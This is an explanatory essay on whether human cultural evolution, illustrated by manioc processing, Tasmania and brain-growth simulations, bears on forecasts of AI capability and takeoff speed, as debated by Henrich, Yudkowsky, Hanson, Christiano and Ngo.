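# How much cultural evolution matters for the future of AI

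## What is cultural evolution, and why is its relevance to AI disputed?

Cultural evolution is change in what a population knows, does and values, as its members learn from one another and selectively keep what they learn. Scholars of language had the idea before Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. The modern field dates from the 1980s, when Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman, and separately Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, formulated the idea mathematically (Mesoudi 2024, *Cultural Evolution*). Some of its leading researchers think that this process, more than individual intelligence, made humans so powerful.

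That opinion has entered the debate about AI because many forecasts of what AI will do, and how fast, start from an account of what intelligence did for humans. Others think cultural evolution makes no difference to the questions that need answers soon. They have several reasons, and one could be right even if another is wrong.

### Variation, transmission and selection

Researchers in the field use "culture" in a technical sense. Richerson and Boyd's definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007) treats as typical, is information that can affect a person's behaviour and that the person acquired from other members of the species through teaching, imitation or other social learning. Recipes, grammatical habits and beliefs about whom to trust all count. *Machine culture* (2023), by Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, gives nearly the same definition but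 says the information comes from "other individuals", without mentioning species. That wording allows machines to take part in culture.

For such information to evolve, people must differ in what they know or do (variation), and they must pass it on to others through watching, teaching or talk (transmission). Some versions must also spread more than others, perhaps because they are more useful or fit better with existing habits (selection). The Cultural Evolution Society's *What is cultural evolution?* gives the example of "chide", whose past tense is "chid" for some people and "chided" for others. People copy the form they hear, and if "chided" is easier to remember, it spreads without anyone having to plan it. Versions can also become more or less common by chance alone, which researchers call drift.

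According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Joseph Fracchia and Richard Lewontin object to describing cultural change as "selection". They argue that nothing in culture properly corresponds to biological reproduction or natural selection, and that the analogy leaves out the power relations and particular histories that explain cultural change. Most researchers in the field no longer rely on the full analogy. They track how common each version of a trait is in a population and study how people's learning habits change those frequencies, and the arguments about AI depend only on this more limited approach.

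### Manioc

Manioc, or cassava, is a tropical root crop and a staple or emergency food for more than 500 million people. Its bitter varieties release hydrogen cyanide when people eat them raw or badly prepared. A large dose makes people sick at once. The harm from small doses over years is harder to notice, because the food tastes fine and the goitres, nerve damage and leg paralysis appear much later.

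Joseph Henrich, an evolutionary biologist at Harvard, made bitter manioc a standard example with a chapter of his book *The Secret of Our Success* (2016). The University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?* includes long passages from it. Henrich describes the Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon, whose women scrape, grate and wash the roots to separate the liquid, starch and fibre. They boil the liquid into a drink, but the starch and fibre must sit for two more days before they are baked and eaten. This work takes about a quarter of the women's day. Societies in the Americas that have lived on bitter manioc for thousands of years show no evidence of chronic poisoning.

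Traditional methods in the Americas, Africa and Asia combine peeling, grating, pounding, soaking, fermenting, boiling and drying in many different ways, and these differences are the variation in this case. Fogarty and Hoyle (2026), in *The evolutionary accessibility of cultural fitness landscapes*, give rough estimates for a simple four-step version. Peeling removes half the cyanide. A day of soaking removes 31 per cent of whatever cyanide remains when it starts, and 25 minutes of boiling likewise removes 45 per cent. Grating removes none by itself, but it breaks up the root's cells, which Fogarty and Hoyle assume raises the share removed by soaking to 41 per cent. Together, peeling and boiling leave about 28 per cent of the original cyanide, and all four steps leave about 16 per cent.

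Suppose that a community adopts the steps one at a time and keeps a new one only if it makes the food safer. A community that tries grating before it has adopted soaking will see no gain and drop it. It can therefore adopt grating only after soaking, which rules out 12 of the 24 orders in which it could adopt the four steps. Fogarty and Hoyle stress that their values are for demonstration, but the exercise helps show how a population can miss a good technique whose parts are all simple.

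Young Tukanoans learn the sequence from their elders. They could hardly work it out from experience, because the method is so effective that they have probably rarely met anyone with cyanide poisoning. Transmission can break down. Around Kahemba, in the Democratic Republic of Congo near the Angolan border, people have moved back and forth between the two countries as conditions changed. Michael Boivin runs a research programme there on konzo, a paralytic disease caused by badly processed cassava. He told Scutti (*Konzo and bitter cassava*) that amid this instability people don't ferment and dry the roots enough. Either lost knowledge or a lack of time might explain this. As part of the response, Nicole Mashukano teaches village women a wetting method that removes the poison.

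The dispute is about selection. Henrich argues that people copy the healthier, more successful and more prestigious members of their community, mostly without thinking about it. Over generations, methods that keep families healthy displace those that don't, even if nobody knows what the steps are for. He goes further and says that natural selection favoured people who trusted inherited practice over their own judgement.

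Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, doubt this last part. They asked Darna Dufour, whose cyanide measurements Henrich relied on, whether the final days of waiting change the taste. Fermentation during those days gives the bread a sourdough flavour and a texture that Tukanoans prefer, and the wait takes time but hardly any effort. The laborious early steps remove the bitterness and prevent immediate sickness, so their purpose is obvious. Perhaps, then, the cooks wait because they prefer the bread, and the added safety is a side effect. Mercier and Morin admit that conformity could have produced the taste itself, and they suggest testing this by offering both kinds of bread to people from several cultures. Either way, the Tukanoans have inherited a technique whose full safety benefit they could not explain. But the objection weakens the lesson people most often draw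 from manioc, that individual judgement counts for little and tradition deserves blind trust.

### Learning from others and learning alone

Social learning is learning influenced by other people, through example, teaching or language. Individual learning is working things out from one's own interactions with the world. Henrich acknowledges that the two overlap, since someone who experiments alone in a kitchen is using tools, plants and ideas that other people shaped.

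Still, they can give opposite advice. Henrich imagines a self-reliant Tukanoan mother who decides that all the scraping and waiting is meant to remove the bitter taste. She tries some shortcuts, finds one that works, and has more time for her children. Her experiment is sensible and its result is clear, but years or decades later her family falls ill. Henrich calls such a practice "causally opaque", meaning that a person who follows it cannot readily tell what the steps do or how they depend on one another.

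Cumulative culture arises when people preserve improvements by social learning and later generations add to them, building a stock of knowledge that no one could have worked out alone. Henrich (2023), in *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human*, describes a cycle in which each generation learns part of what the last one knew, recombines and filters it, and passes on a larger and better-adapted stock. Many animals have local traditions, but Mesoudi regards humans as the only species whose culture unambiguously accumulates. He reports that researchers don't agree on which mental or social conditions make this possible.

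Cultural evolution still needs individual learning as a source of new variants. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* describes how people use their own intelligence both to invent variants and to choose among them. Fairly weak intelligence, applied by a whole population over many generations, can produce things far better than any lone genius could invent. Even the paper clip and the dinner fork went through a series of worse versions first.

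### Where AI comes in

Cultural evolution could bear on AI in three ways, and it is possible to accept one of them and reject the others.

Cultural evolution could matter to AI forecasts as a historical precedent. Nobody has watched machines go from roughly human-level to far beyond it, so forecasters look to the nearest comparison, the rise of humans over the other apes. If better brains explain that rise, a modest improvement in a machine's design might suddenly make it much more capable. That inference is weaker if culture explains most of the rise, as Henrich holds. Quintin Pope argues in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023) that the abilities of human ancestors rose smoothly with their brains, and that this made little difference until culture let knowledge build up across generations. He thinks AI research has no comparably large source of untapped progress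 that someone could suddenly exploit. Others accept the same history but still expect AI to advance quickly, because they think a machine could tell valuable traditions from useless ones much better than humans can.

AI systems also take part in cultural evolution themselves. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, learns from an enormous collection of human writing, and people in turn learn from its answers. Brinkmann and colleagues call culture that machines generate or mediate "machine culture", and they find machines in all three parts of cultural evolution. Image generators add variation, chatbots transmit knowledge, and the recommender systems that rank what people see online affect selection, meaning which items survive and spread. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026) describes large language models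 as both a mirror and an engine of culture, because researchers can use them to study a culture's patterns and their use also changes that culture. AI agents, programs that carry out a task over many steps, can also learn from one another without human involvement, through notes, code or messages that one agent leaves and another picks up.

Finally, norms evolve too, and they govern what people do with AI. Whether a court may rely on a machine's judgement, or a teenager may have a machine companion, depends on what people find acceptable. The economist Robin Hanson worries, in *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, that modern norms drift with too little selection to keep them adaptive. Someone could share that worry even if they think brainpower alone made humans powerful and expect nothing from societies of AI agents.

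### The irrelevance claim

The irrelevance claim is that cultural evolution does not change the answers to near-term questions about AI, meaning questions about systems and decisions up to about 2030. The claim depends partly on that date, because a shift in values that could remake every institution in a century may do very little in four years.

One ground for the claim is that cultural evolution is too slow to matter before advanced AI arrives. By Henrich's account, cassava processing took shape over generations. Even Mesoudi's example of remarkably rapid accumulation, from the Wright brothers' first powered flight to the Moon landing, took 66 years. But the pace varies. Mesoudi notes that culture changes faster when people learn from their peers than from their parents. Cassava reached Africa only in the sixteenth century, and *Improving Safety of Cassava Products* (Chiwona-Karltun, Brimer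 and Jackson, 2022) reports that rural people there soon learned to remove the toxins by methods such as drying and fermenting the roots. Whether they worked this out themselves or learned it from elsewhere, they did not need thousands of years. So the argument from speed depends on when advanced AI arrives, how quickly human values change, and whether AI is already changing human culture. It also depends on whether norms and beliefs spread among AI agents, because the pace of change there is not tied to a human lifetime.

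Someone may instead grant that culture made humans powerful but argue that humans needed it because they live short lives and cannot copy knowledge directly from one mind to another. On this view, raw capability, meaning what a single AI model can do without other agents or the knowledge they have passed on, will be enough. AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, gives the argument some support. According to Brinkmann and colleagues, it started with no human games to learn from, rediscovered human strategies by playing against itself, and went on to find better ones.

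Go, however, has fixed rules, and players soon find out who has won, whereas it may take decades to learn whether a way of preparing manioc is safe. A chemist could find out sooner with a cyanide test, but that test is itself a product of cumulative culture. To judge whether raw capability is enough, one has to know what made humans powerful, whether their case is any guide to the pace of AI, and how much a society of agents adds compared with a better model.

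The last ground for doubt is the most compatible with the view that culture matters. On this argument, AI models have already absorbed what culture has to give by learning from the human record. *Is there a culture overhang* develops a version of this argument. An "overhang" is a store of potential that a newcomer can draw on all at once. If human and artificial minds work on similar principles, the features that make culture easy for people to learn should make it easy for machines too. An AI that learned from culture would then catch up with the human state of the art quickly but find it harder to go further.

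This view is hard to reconcile with the argument from raw capability, because if progress slows once the human record is used up, much of the earlier progress depended on that record. It also assumes that no other record is available. Evidence that AI models can go beyond what human culture has already produced would count against it, as would evidence that AI agents can build up knowledge across generations of their own.

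## Was it culture or individual brainpower that made humans powerful?

Henrich has made his claim that humans owe their power to culture in stronger and weaker forms. In *The Secret of Our Success*, a public lecture with the same title as his book, Henrich (2016) says, "It's not our intelligence." In remarks published by CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, he says intelligence played a part, though not the most important one.

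An early example in the lecture is the Burke and Wills expedition, which set out across Australia in 1860 and got stuck along Cooper's Creek. The explorers couldn't hunt, fish or tell which plants were edible, though Henrich says any local adolescent could. They lived for a time on fish that local Aboriginal people gave them, and watched these people make bread from nardoo, a water fern that Aboriginal cooks grind and leach before heating. Without these steps, nardoo is indigestible and toxic, and it depletes the body's vitamin B1.

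The explorers had the same kind of brain as the Aboriginal people who fed them, so the two groups must have fared differently because of what they had learned. But because their brains were alike, the case can't show what separates humans from apes. A chimpanzee raised among the same Aboriginal families would not have learned to bake nardoo bread.

### How know-how and brains could have driven each other

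On the cultural account, a feedback loop made humans different from apes. Once human ancestors had some useful know-how, those who were good at learning from others had more surviving children. Better learners preserved more of the know-how and added to it, which made being a good learner even more of an advantage. Henrich suggests that culture became the main force behind human genetic evolution about two million years ago (quoted in Collins, 2016, *Henrich's The Secret of Our Success*).

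In *What Makes Us Smart?*, Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) estimate that the human line gained 56 billion neurons as it evolved. They argue that natural selection favoured these neurons because they helped people learn from others and teach them, rather than solve problems alone. Large brains are hard to feed and to give birth to. Henrich and Muthukrishna think shorter pregnancies, longer childhoods and menopause evolved in response. When even large brains could no longer hold everything a group knew, people began to divide the knowledge among themselves.

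They accept that a modern adult is cleverer than a chimpanzee, but argue that much of this cleverness is learned, because culture supplies tools for thinking, such as counting systems and fractions.

Henrich and Muthukrishna also describe a connected population as a "collective brain" whose inventiveness depends on its size, how well connected its people are, how well they pass on what they know and how differently they think. A larger population makes more lucky discoveries and is less likely to lose a rare skill when the few people who have it die. More contact also helps, but only up to a point, because a closely connected population can settle on one solution before a better one has had time to develop. Their example is the electric car. In 1900 more than a third of the cars made in the United States were electric, but the Model T, which Ford launched in 1908, beat them on price and range,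 and electric cars largely disappeared from American roads for a century.

Some of their evidence comes from Winkler and colleagues, who combined American patent data with census data from 1880 to 1940. Counties with more people produced more patents per person, and the effect was stronger in counties with more varied surnames, which the researchers used as a rough measure of diversity. People with the same surname patented more if they lived in a more diverse county. Like the story of Burke and Wills, though, this evidence compares humans with other humans.

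### A simulation of brain growth

The Cultural Brain Hypothesis is the idea that brains grew because they store and manage useful knowledge, whether an animal works it out alone or learns it from others. Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018) simulated this on a computer in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*. The simulation starts with 50 groups of ten individuals, who have very small brains, no knowledge and no tendency to learn from others. It runs for 200,000 generations, which would be five or six million years for humans. Each generation goes through four stages.

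In the birth stage, groups that know more can support more members. Knowledgeable individuals may also have more children than others in their group, and Muthukrishna and colleagues vary how large this advantage is. Each child has one parent, from whom it inherits its brain size, its tendency to learn socially, its tendency to learn from adults other than the parent, and its skill at choosing a knowledgeable adult to learn from. Mutations occasionally change these traits.

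In the learning stage, a child either learns from its parent or works things out alone. A child that works alone gains knowledge roughly in proportion to its brain size. One that learns from its parent gains, on average, a certain fraction of what the parent knows, called the fidelity of transmission. Some children do better or worse than average by chance, but nobody can know more than their brain can hold. In a second round, the young can try again alone or copy another adult in the group, and they keep the result only if it improves on what they have.

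Next comes migration, when one individual in ten moves to another group and takes its knowledge along.

The selection stage decides who lives to reproduce. An individual with brain size *b* and knowledge *a* dies with probability

(*b*² / 10,000) × e^(−λ*a*/*b*)

where λ measures how much knowledge helps survival in a given environment. Someone with an empty brain of size 50 has a 25 per cent risk of dying. If knowledge fills the brain and λ is 1, the risk falls to about 9 per cent. Doubling the size of an empty brain quadruples the risk, so a larger brain pays for itself only if there is enough knowledge to put in it.

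Most settings of the model produced species that learned mainly alone. Muthukrishna and colleagues counted a species as having cumulative culture if a member with an average brain had less than a 0.1 per cent chance of working out the group's average knowledge on its own. Few species met this threshold, because it required all of the following: almost perfect transmission of knowledge, an environment that rewarded knowledge well, and knowledgeable individuals who had only slightly more children than others. If they had far more, large-brained solitary learners took over and the population often died out.

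Individual learning also had to be good, though not so good that copying was pointless. In another set of runs by Muthukrishna and colleagues, everyone began as a social learner. There was nothing worth copying, so individual learners quickly took over, and social learning recovered only after the individual learners had built up some knowledge. In this model, culture can't start without a fair amount of individual brainpower.

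A simulation can show that such a feedback is possible, but not that it happened. Markov and Markov (2020), in *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains*, also found it plausible in a separate simulation, provided that members of a social species occasionally invent useful but mentally demanding behaviours. The simulation by Muthukrishna and colleagues matches real animals only loosely. Among its simulated species that rely on social learning, the correlation between brain size and group size is 0.72, compared with 0.48 to 0.61 in real primates. The correlation between brain size and the length of the juvenile period is only 0.17 in the simulation, compared with 0.61 in primates. The researchers did not tune their settings to fit these data, and they call the comparison qualitative.

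### Geniuses and butterflies

Henrich argues that contact with others matters more than cleverness. *Book Review*, an essay in the Living Ideas newsletter, quotes the thought experiment he uses in his book to support this. It compares two large populations, the geniuses and the butterflies. A genius invents a certain tool once in ten lifetimes, and a butterfly once in a thousand. Each genius has one friend to learn from, and each butterfly has ten. A friend who has the tool succeeds in passing it on half the time. Henrich says about 18 per cent of the geniuses will end up with the tool, compared with 99.9 per cent of the butterflies.

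The figures are easy to check. Let *p* be the share of people who have the tool once that share has stopped changing. Someone lacks the tool only if they fail to invent it and also fail to get it from every one of their friends. Any given friend has the tool with probability *p* and passes it on half the time, so the chance of getting it from that friend is *p*/2. If *g* is the chance of inventing the tool and *k* is the number of friends, then

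1 − *p* = (1 − *g*)(1 − *p*/2)^*k*

For the geniuses this becomes 1 − *p* = 0.9(1 − *p*/2), which gives *p* = 0.1/0.55, or 18 per cent. For the butterflies *p* is close to 1. Nearly all their friends have the tool, and the chance of failing to learn it from ten such friends is about one in a thousand.

The same equation shows what happens if both populations have the same number of friends.

| Friends per person | Geniuses with the tool | Butterflies with the tool |
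|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 48% | 6% |
| 3 | 81% | 76% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 99.9% |

The share of butterflies who have the tool jumps when each has three friends instead of two. While the tool is still rare, a person who has it and has *k* friends passes it on to *k*/2 others on average. If that number is above one, a few inventors are enough for the tool to spread like an infection. If it is below one, the tool stays rare unless many people invent it for themselves. Henrich put his geniuses well below this threshold and his butterflies well above it.

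His conclusion therefore depends on the numbers, as Collins also points out. If friends passed on the tool only one time in ten, 11 per cent of the geniuses would have it and fewer than 5 per cent of the butterflies. Henrich also assumes that geniuses are no better than butterflies at learning from a friend. If a genius learned successfully nine times out of ten, 53 per cent of geniuses would have the tool, even with one friend each. If they never failed, all of them would eventually have it. The example shows that contact can make up for a lack of inventiveness, but not that brainpower is unimportant, because brainpower may be what makes people good at learning from one another.

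### Population size, toolkits and Tasmania

In a laboratory experiment, Henrich and Muthukrishna tested the effect of contact. Participants had to reproduce a picture with a complex image-editing program, then passed on their result and up to two pages of advice to the next "generation". Some learners had one predecessor and others had five. According to Henrich, by the tenth generation everyone with five predecessors was more skilled than everyone with one. In a second experiment, which began with experts, skill declined more slowly and levelled off higher when learners had five predecessors.

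Each experiment had 100 participants. If the conditions and generations were equal in size, the striking result in the tenth generation compares two groups of five people. The result is still good evidence that access to more teachers can preserve a difficult skill, because the effect didn't require anyone in either condition to be cleverer.

Evidence from real societies is harder to interpret. In 2010, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared the fishing and shellfish-gathering tools of ten societies in Oceania. Larger populations had more tools (a standardised coefficient of about 0.8) and more complex ones (about 0.7). Henrich reports that the result holds after many controls for ecology, but ten societies are too few to control for many things at once. Causation could also run the other way, since better fishing tools can feed more people. Muthukrishna and colleagues include this effect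 in their simulation, where knowledge raises the number of individuals a group can support.

Tasmania is Henrich's example of a collective brain that shrank. Rising seas cut the island off from the rest of Australia. Its roughly 4,000 hunter-gatherers had a toolkit of only about 24 items, which Henrich describes as the simplest technology of any people ever encountered. They had no bone tools, fishing spears, nets, boomerangs or fitted winter clothing. Aboriginal people across the Bass Strait in Victoria had almost everything the Tasmanians had, plus hundreds of specialised tools. Henrich concludes that the Tasmanians gradually lost skills because they had too few people to learn from.

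He reasons that most people who copy a difficult skill end up worse at it than their teacher, but a few end up better, and the next generation can learn from them. Suppose copies vary along a bell curve and the typical copy is one standard deviation worse than the original. The best of four copies will match the original on average. If the typical copy is two standard deviations worse, matching the original takes about 27 copies, and if three, more than 400. So harder skills need larger populations, and a population that suddenly shrinks may lose them.

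By this calculation, 4,000 people should have been able to keep all but the very hardest skills. Henrich could reply that they lived in scattered bands, so each learner met only a small fraction of the 4,000. The explanation depends on how many people each learner met, which is hard to know.

He also says that the Tasmanians "lost or never evolved" the missing technologies, which covers two different possibilities. If mainlanders invented a tool after the seas rose, its absence from Tasmania shows that isolation keeps new ideas out, not that a small population forgets old ones. Some tools may also have stopped being worth making as the climate and food supply changed. Victoria is a useful comparison but not a true control, and Tasmania is a single case. The case is better evidence that isolation holds technology back than it is for any particular explanation of how skills disappear.

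### Apes and toddlers

All of this evidence compares people with other people, but researchers have to compare species to find out what human brains contribute. In 2007, Esther Herrmann, Michael Tomasello and colleagues tested chimpanzees, orangutans and young children on physical and social problems. The children were too young to have acquired most of the mental tools that culture provides. *Book Review*, summarising Henrich's account of the results, says the children were not much better than the apes at reasoning about space, quantities or causes, but far better at social learning.

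This is the main experimental support for the cultural intelligence hypothesis, which holds that humans outperform other apes mainly because they learn better from one another. If toddlers are about as good as other apes at physical reasoning but much better at learning from others, the gap in physical reasoning that appears later could come from what they learn. Henrich adds that humans get much smarter between the ages of two and a half and 25, while apes do not.

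But the study can't show why humans improve so much. They may learn better ways of thinking from their culture, or their brains may be able to absorb and combine far more information, an advantage that might barely show at two and a half. Probably both are true. Toddlers have also spent their whole lives among people who talk to them and show them things, so their social skills are not purely innate. And when a human demonstrates a solution, only the child is watching a member of its own species.

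Other comparisons make human brainpower look unimpressive. Collins reports that a trained chimpanzee is often better than a human at remembering the order of ten digits flashed briefly on a screen. Chimpanzees also find the best strategy faster than humans do in matching pennies, a simple game of outguessing an opponent. The chimpanzee's training may explain part of its success with the digits, and both tasks are narrow.

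### The case for general capacity

Cantlon and Piantadosi's *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (2024) argues from comparative evidence that humans differ from other primates because human brains can process more information of every kind. By capacity, they mean how much information a mind can store, and how much it can pass between parts such as memory and attention in a given time. They think a genetic increase in this capacity is enough to explain language, mathematics, complex tools and other distinctively human abilities, with no special adaptation for any of them.

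If so, other animals should have simple versions of abilities that people regard as uniquely human. Cantlon and Piantadosi list studies in which non-human primates imitate, teach, cooperate, follow another's gaze and work out what others know, though these abilities are narrower and shallower than in humans.

Humans should also do better on basic tests unrelated to social life. Cantlon and Piantadosi report that humans remember objects and sequences better, retain memories longer, have more self-control and are faster at simple learning. These findings conflict with Henrich's conclusions from the chimpanzee studies, and they cover a much wider range of tasks than the flashing-digits test.

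They also treat imitation as partly a matter of capacity. In one study, some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys learned one- or two-stage solutions to puzzle boxes by watching others, but only three- and four-year-old children learned the three-stage solutions. An animal that can keep track of two steps but not three can't learn a three-step procedure, however carefully it watches, so a small increase in capacity could open up a new class of skills. The geniuses, too, would do much better if intelligence helped them learn from their only friend. But the children had grown up with human teachers, so the study can't separate the effect of their brains from that of their upbringing.

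The biological evidence avoids some of this difficulty. A species' number of cortical neurons is fixed before birth, and across species it predicts self-control and the ability to judge quantities precisely. Humans produce these neurons for longer before birth than other primates do. Crows and their relatives do about as well as non-human primates on many tasks, and Cantlon and Piantadosi attribute this to a similar density of neurons. Density also matters for Henrich's argument, which *Book Review* repeats, that Neanderthals had larger brains than modern humans but were less successful. A skull shows how large a brain was but not how many neurons it contained.

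None of this shows how much a human could do with that capacity but no inherited knowledge. Cantlon and Piantadosi accept that people have to learn language, mathematics and technology. Capacity may explain why a child can learn fractions and a chimpanzee can't, but someone still had to invent fractions and teach them.

### Can the two causes be separated?

It makes little sense to give culture and brainpower fixed shares of the credit, because the contribution of each depends on how much of the other is already there. The geniuses and butterflies illustrate this. In a population of butterflies with one friend each, 0.2 per cent have the tool. Giving them ten friends each raises the figure to 99.9 per cent, and making them as inventive as geniuses after that changes almost nothing. But if they become as inventive as geniuses first, that adds 18 percentage points, and the extra friends then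 add the other 82.

The two theories also overlap. In the simulation by Muthukrishna and colleagues, a larger brain makes an animal better at solving problems alone even if it evolved because of social learning, which is close to a general increase in capacity. Cantlon and Piantadosi regard their theory as compatible with versions of the cultural account in which learning and memory improved generally. The two sides still disagree about why natural selection favoured the larger brain. Henrich and Muthukrishna think the advantage came from learning and passing on culture, while Cantlon and Piantadosi think greater capacity helped with every kind of thinking.

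The answer also depends on which difference one wants to explain. Chimpanzees don't acquire human culture even when humans raise them, so the difference between the species must begin with the brain. But brains can't have evolved much in the last few centuries, so almost all of the growth in human power over that time must come from culture. Collins notes, for example, that people in small-scale societies may have vocabularies of 3,000 to 5,000 words, while a typical American 17-year-old knows 40,000 to 60,000. Until a few hundred years ago, most people couldn't write.

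Collins sees a puzzle here for Henrich. If brains use a lot of energy and grew to hold the culture available at the time, it is unclear why people had so much room left for knowledge that did not yet exist. Perhaps they had less room than it seems, because a count of words leaves out a forager's knowledge of plants, animals and places. Or the capacity may have evolved partly for other reasons, which would support Cantlon and Piantadosi's view. Muthukrishna and colleagues suggest that once brains could grow no further, societies found other ways to increase what they knew, such as schooling and dividing knowledge among specialists. That explains how people came to use more of their capacity, but not why they had the spare capacity in the first place.

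## Does the human case show how fast AI will advance?

The period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it is known as takeoff. Forecasters disagree about how long it will last and how abrupt it will be. Those who expect a sudden jump often cite the rise of humans over the other apes, in an argument that runs like this:

1. Humans and chimpanzees share an ancestor that lived only a few million years ago, and their brains are still built on the same plan.
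2. Humans are vastly more powerful than chimpanzees.
3. So a fairly small improvement in a mind can bring an enormous gain in power.
4. AI developers may hit on an improvement like that, and they work much faster than natural selection does.
5. AI may therefore go from unimpressive to overwhelming in a short time.

Even if better brains explain most of human success, it's unclear how to convert evolutionary time into engineering time. Six million years is about 0.16 per cent of the history of life, and the same share of the 70 years since AI research began is about six weeks. But six million years also allows about 200,000 generations of selection, and no AI project has gone through anything like that many versions of a model. The history of apes may be evidence that minds can improve in jumps, but we can't use it to work out how long a jump would take in AI.

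### Yudkowsky and Hanson

In 2008 Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, debated the question on a blog. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected a gradual change like the agricultural and industrial revolutions, with many people improving many technologies over decades or centuries. Each invention would make others possible, as gears led to the steam engine and the steam engine to the railway.

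Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, set out the case for a much more sudden advance. He starts from an idea the mathematician I. J. Good published in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design a still better machine, which could do the same again. Whether this process speeds up or peters out depends on how much further improvement each improvement makes possible.

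Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led, on average, to 1.0006 new ones, and the reactor's output doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow only because a small share of the neutrons were released after a delay. If the neutrons released immediately had reached 1.0006 on their own, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. For AI, a figure below one means that progress fizzles out, slightly above one means steady growth, and well above one means an explosion.

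Yudkowsky attributes the forecast of steady growth to Hanson, though he says Hanson has not confirmed that this account is fair. In this forecast, no single AI contributes more than a tiny share of the world's research, and growth speeds up smoothly as AI becomes cheaper and does more of the work.

Hanson's forecast is gradual only compared with Yudkowsky's. He has modelled an economy that runs on software copies of human brains, and he predicts it would double in size every month to every year. An economy growing at 3 per cent a year takes about 23 years to double. He and Yudkowsky disagree more about whether one project could leave everyone else behind than about whether AI will transform the world quickly.

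### Why brains kept growing

Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains. Yudkowsky thinks we can infer very little from this figure alone, because most of the difference between the species probably lies in how their brains work. If enlarging an ancestral brain had been enough, humans would probably have evolved much sooner, since evolution can change the size of an organ quickly. But the step to humans did not require a hundredfold increase in brain size, which counts against the idea that every modest gain in intelligence needs a huge increase in computing power.

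Yudkowsky also argues from the brain's energy use that better thinking remained advantageous throughout human evolution. A human brain consumes about 20 per cent of the body's energy. Suppose that a mutation lets it do the same thinking with 19 per cent. If additional thinking were of little use, natural selection would favour a smaller brain and use the saved energy for something else, such as the immune system. Instead, the brains of human ancestors grew. Improvements in how the brain worked must therefore have made additional brain tissue more worth having, much as cheaper lighting can lead people to spend more on lighting.

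This is good evidence that the benefits of a larger brain did not quickly run out, but it does not show what the larger brain was for. On Henrich and Muthukrishna's account, brains grew because there was more and more to learn from other people. If so, the fossils reflect the growing value of culture, and we should not expect the same benefits for a machine that was better only at solving problems on its own. Yudkowsky himself says that the fossil record gives hardly any numbers. For example, the difficulty of childbirth may have kept heads from growing further, even if a larger brain would have been much more capable.

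### Can the human gain happen again?

Yudkowsky also considers the cultural objection, in a series of points and replies. Humans, unlike chimpanzees, have landed on the Moon, but there are also many more humans, and they communicate far better. The more of the difference we attribute to numbers and language, the less we can attribute to the individual brain. A species can start to accumulate knowledge only once. If most human power came from that, there is no reason to expect a machine with a somewhat better mind than a human's to gain as much again.

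One reply is that humans needed better brains before they could develop numbers and language. Even if chimpanzees could transfer skills directly between brains, they probably wouldn't understand linear algebra after a million years. Yudkowsky accepts that this does not fully answer the objection, because speech and writing still changed what a brain of a given quality could achieve.

He finds it more promising to ask how far humans have got with sharing knowledge. They have to put what they know into words, and a student may need years to learn what a teacher could do in an afternoon. AI systems might transfer complete skills and copy an Einstein thousands of times, and the copies could read one another's thoughts. Perhaps humans are only 1 per cent of the way past the threshold.

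But passing on the first 1 per cent of what individuals learn may have brought most of the benefit. Yudkowsky imagines a civilisation whose success depends on how much thinking it can accumulate. A thousand individuals who pass on a little of what they learn might outdo 100 million who pass on nothing, but that doesn't mean a thousand who pass on everything would outdo 100 million who pass on a little.

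He cites the printing press as evidence against this. If the first step in sharing knowledge brought most of the gain, it is odd that printing seems to have done more for civilisation than speech or writing. But the comparison is weak, because printing arrived in a world that already had writing, large populations and plenty of texts to print, and these produced some of the gains that followed.

Yudkowsky is willing to believe that human ancestors crossed important thresholds, but he is "extremely skeptical" that all the big ones are in the past. Humans cannot add new hardware to their brains or rewrite the code that runs on them, but an AI might do both. He also admits that records of past growth can hardly confirm or refute a claim that some gain was unique. His best reasons for expecting another jump are therefore facts about computers, and they don't depend on comparing humans with chimpanzees.

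### What natural selection favoured

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, accepts that humans became powerful abruptly but denies that AI must do the same. Richard Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes his argument that natural selection was not favouring the ability to do science, design technology or accumulate culture among chimpanzees. Some simple change might have made them much better at these things, but it would have brought an individual chimpanzee little benefit. Shared knowledge greatly benefits humanity as a whole but barely benefits the person who passes it on. Once circumstances changed and selection began to favour these abilities, they could improve very quickly.

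AI developers, by contrast, select for usefulness all along. Christiano argues that they will already have adopted any simple change that makes a system more useful, so he expects AI's usefulness to rise fairly smoothly. Features that nobody is trying to improve can still change suddenly, as they often do in other technologies.

Ngo tests this by asking why other animals have so little culture. He gives a 45 per cent chance that the main reason is the one Christiano suggests, that selection did not directly favour cultural skills. But he gives a 40 per cent chance that such skills are of little use until an animal is already good at thinking and at social life, and a 15 per cent chance that they are too complex to evolve without those abilities. He calls these figures very rough.

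If culture is useless below a certain level of ability, natural selection did not overlook anything. The jump came from the nature of the problem, and AI developers might run into it too. In support, Ngo cites work by Lewis and Laland on how accurately animals copy one another. Suppose that each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *f*. Counting the inventor, the skill will then pass through an average of

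1 / (1 − *f*)

individuals before someone gets it wrong. When *f* is 90 per cent, the skill reaches ten individuals. At 95 per cent it reaches 20, and at 99 per cent it reaches 100. A steady improvement in copying therefore produces a faster and faster rise in how long a skill survives, and in how much time there is for someone to improve it.

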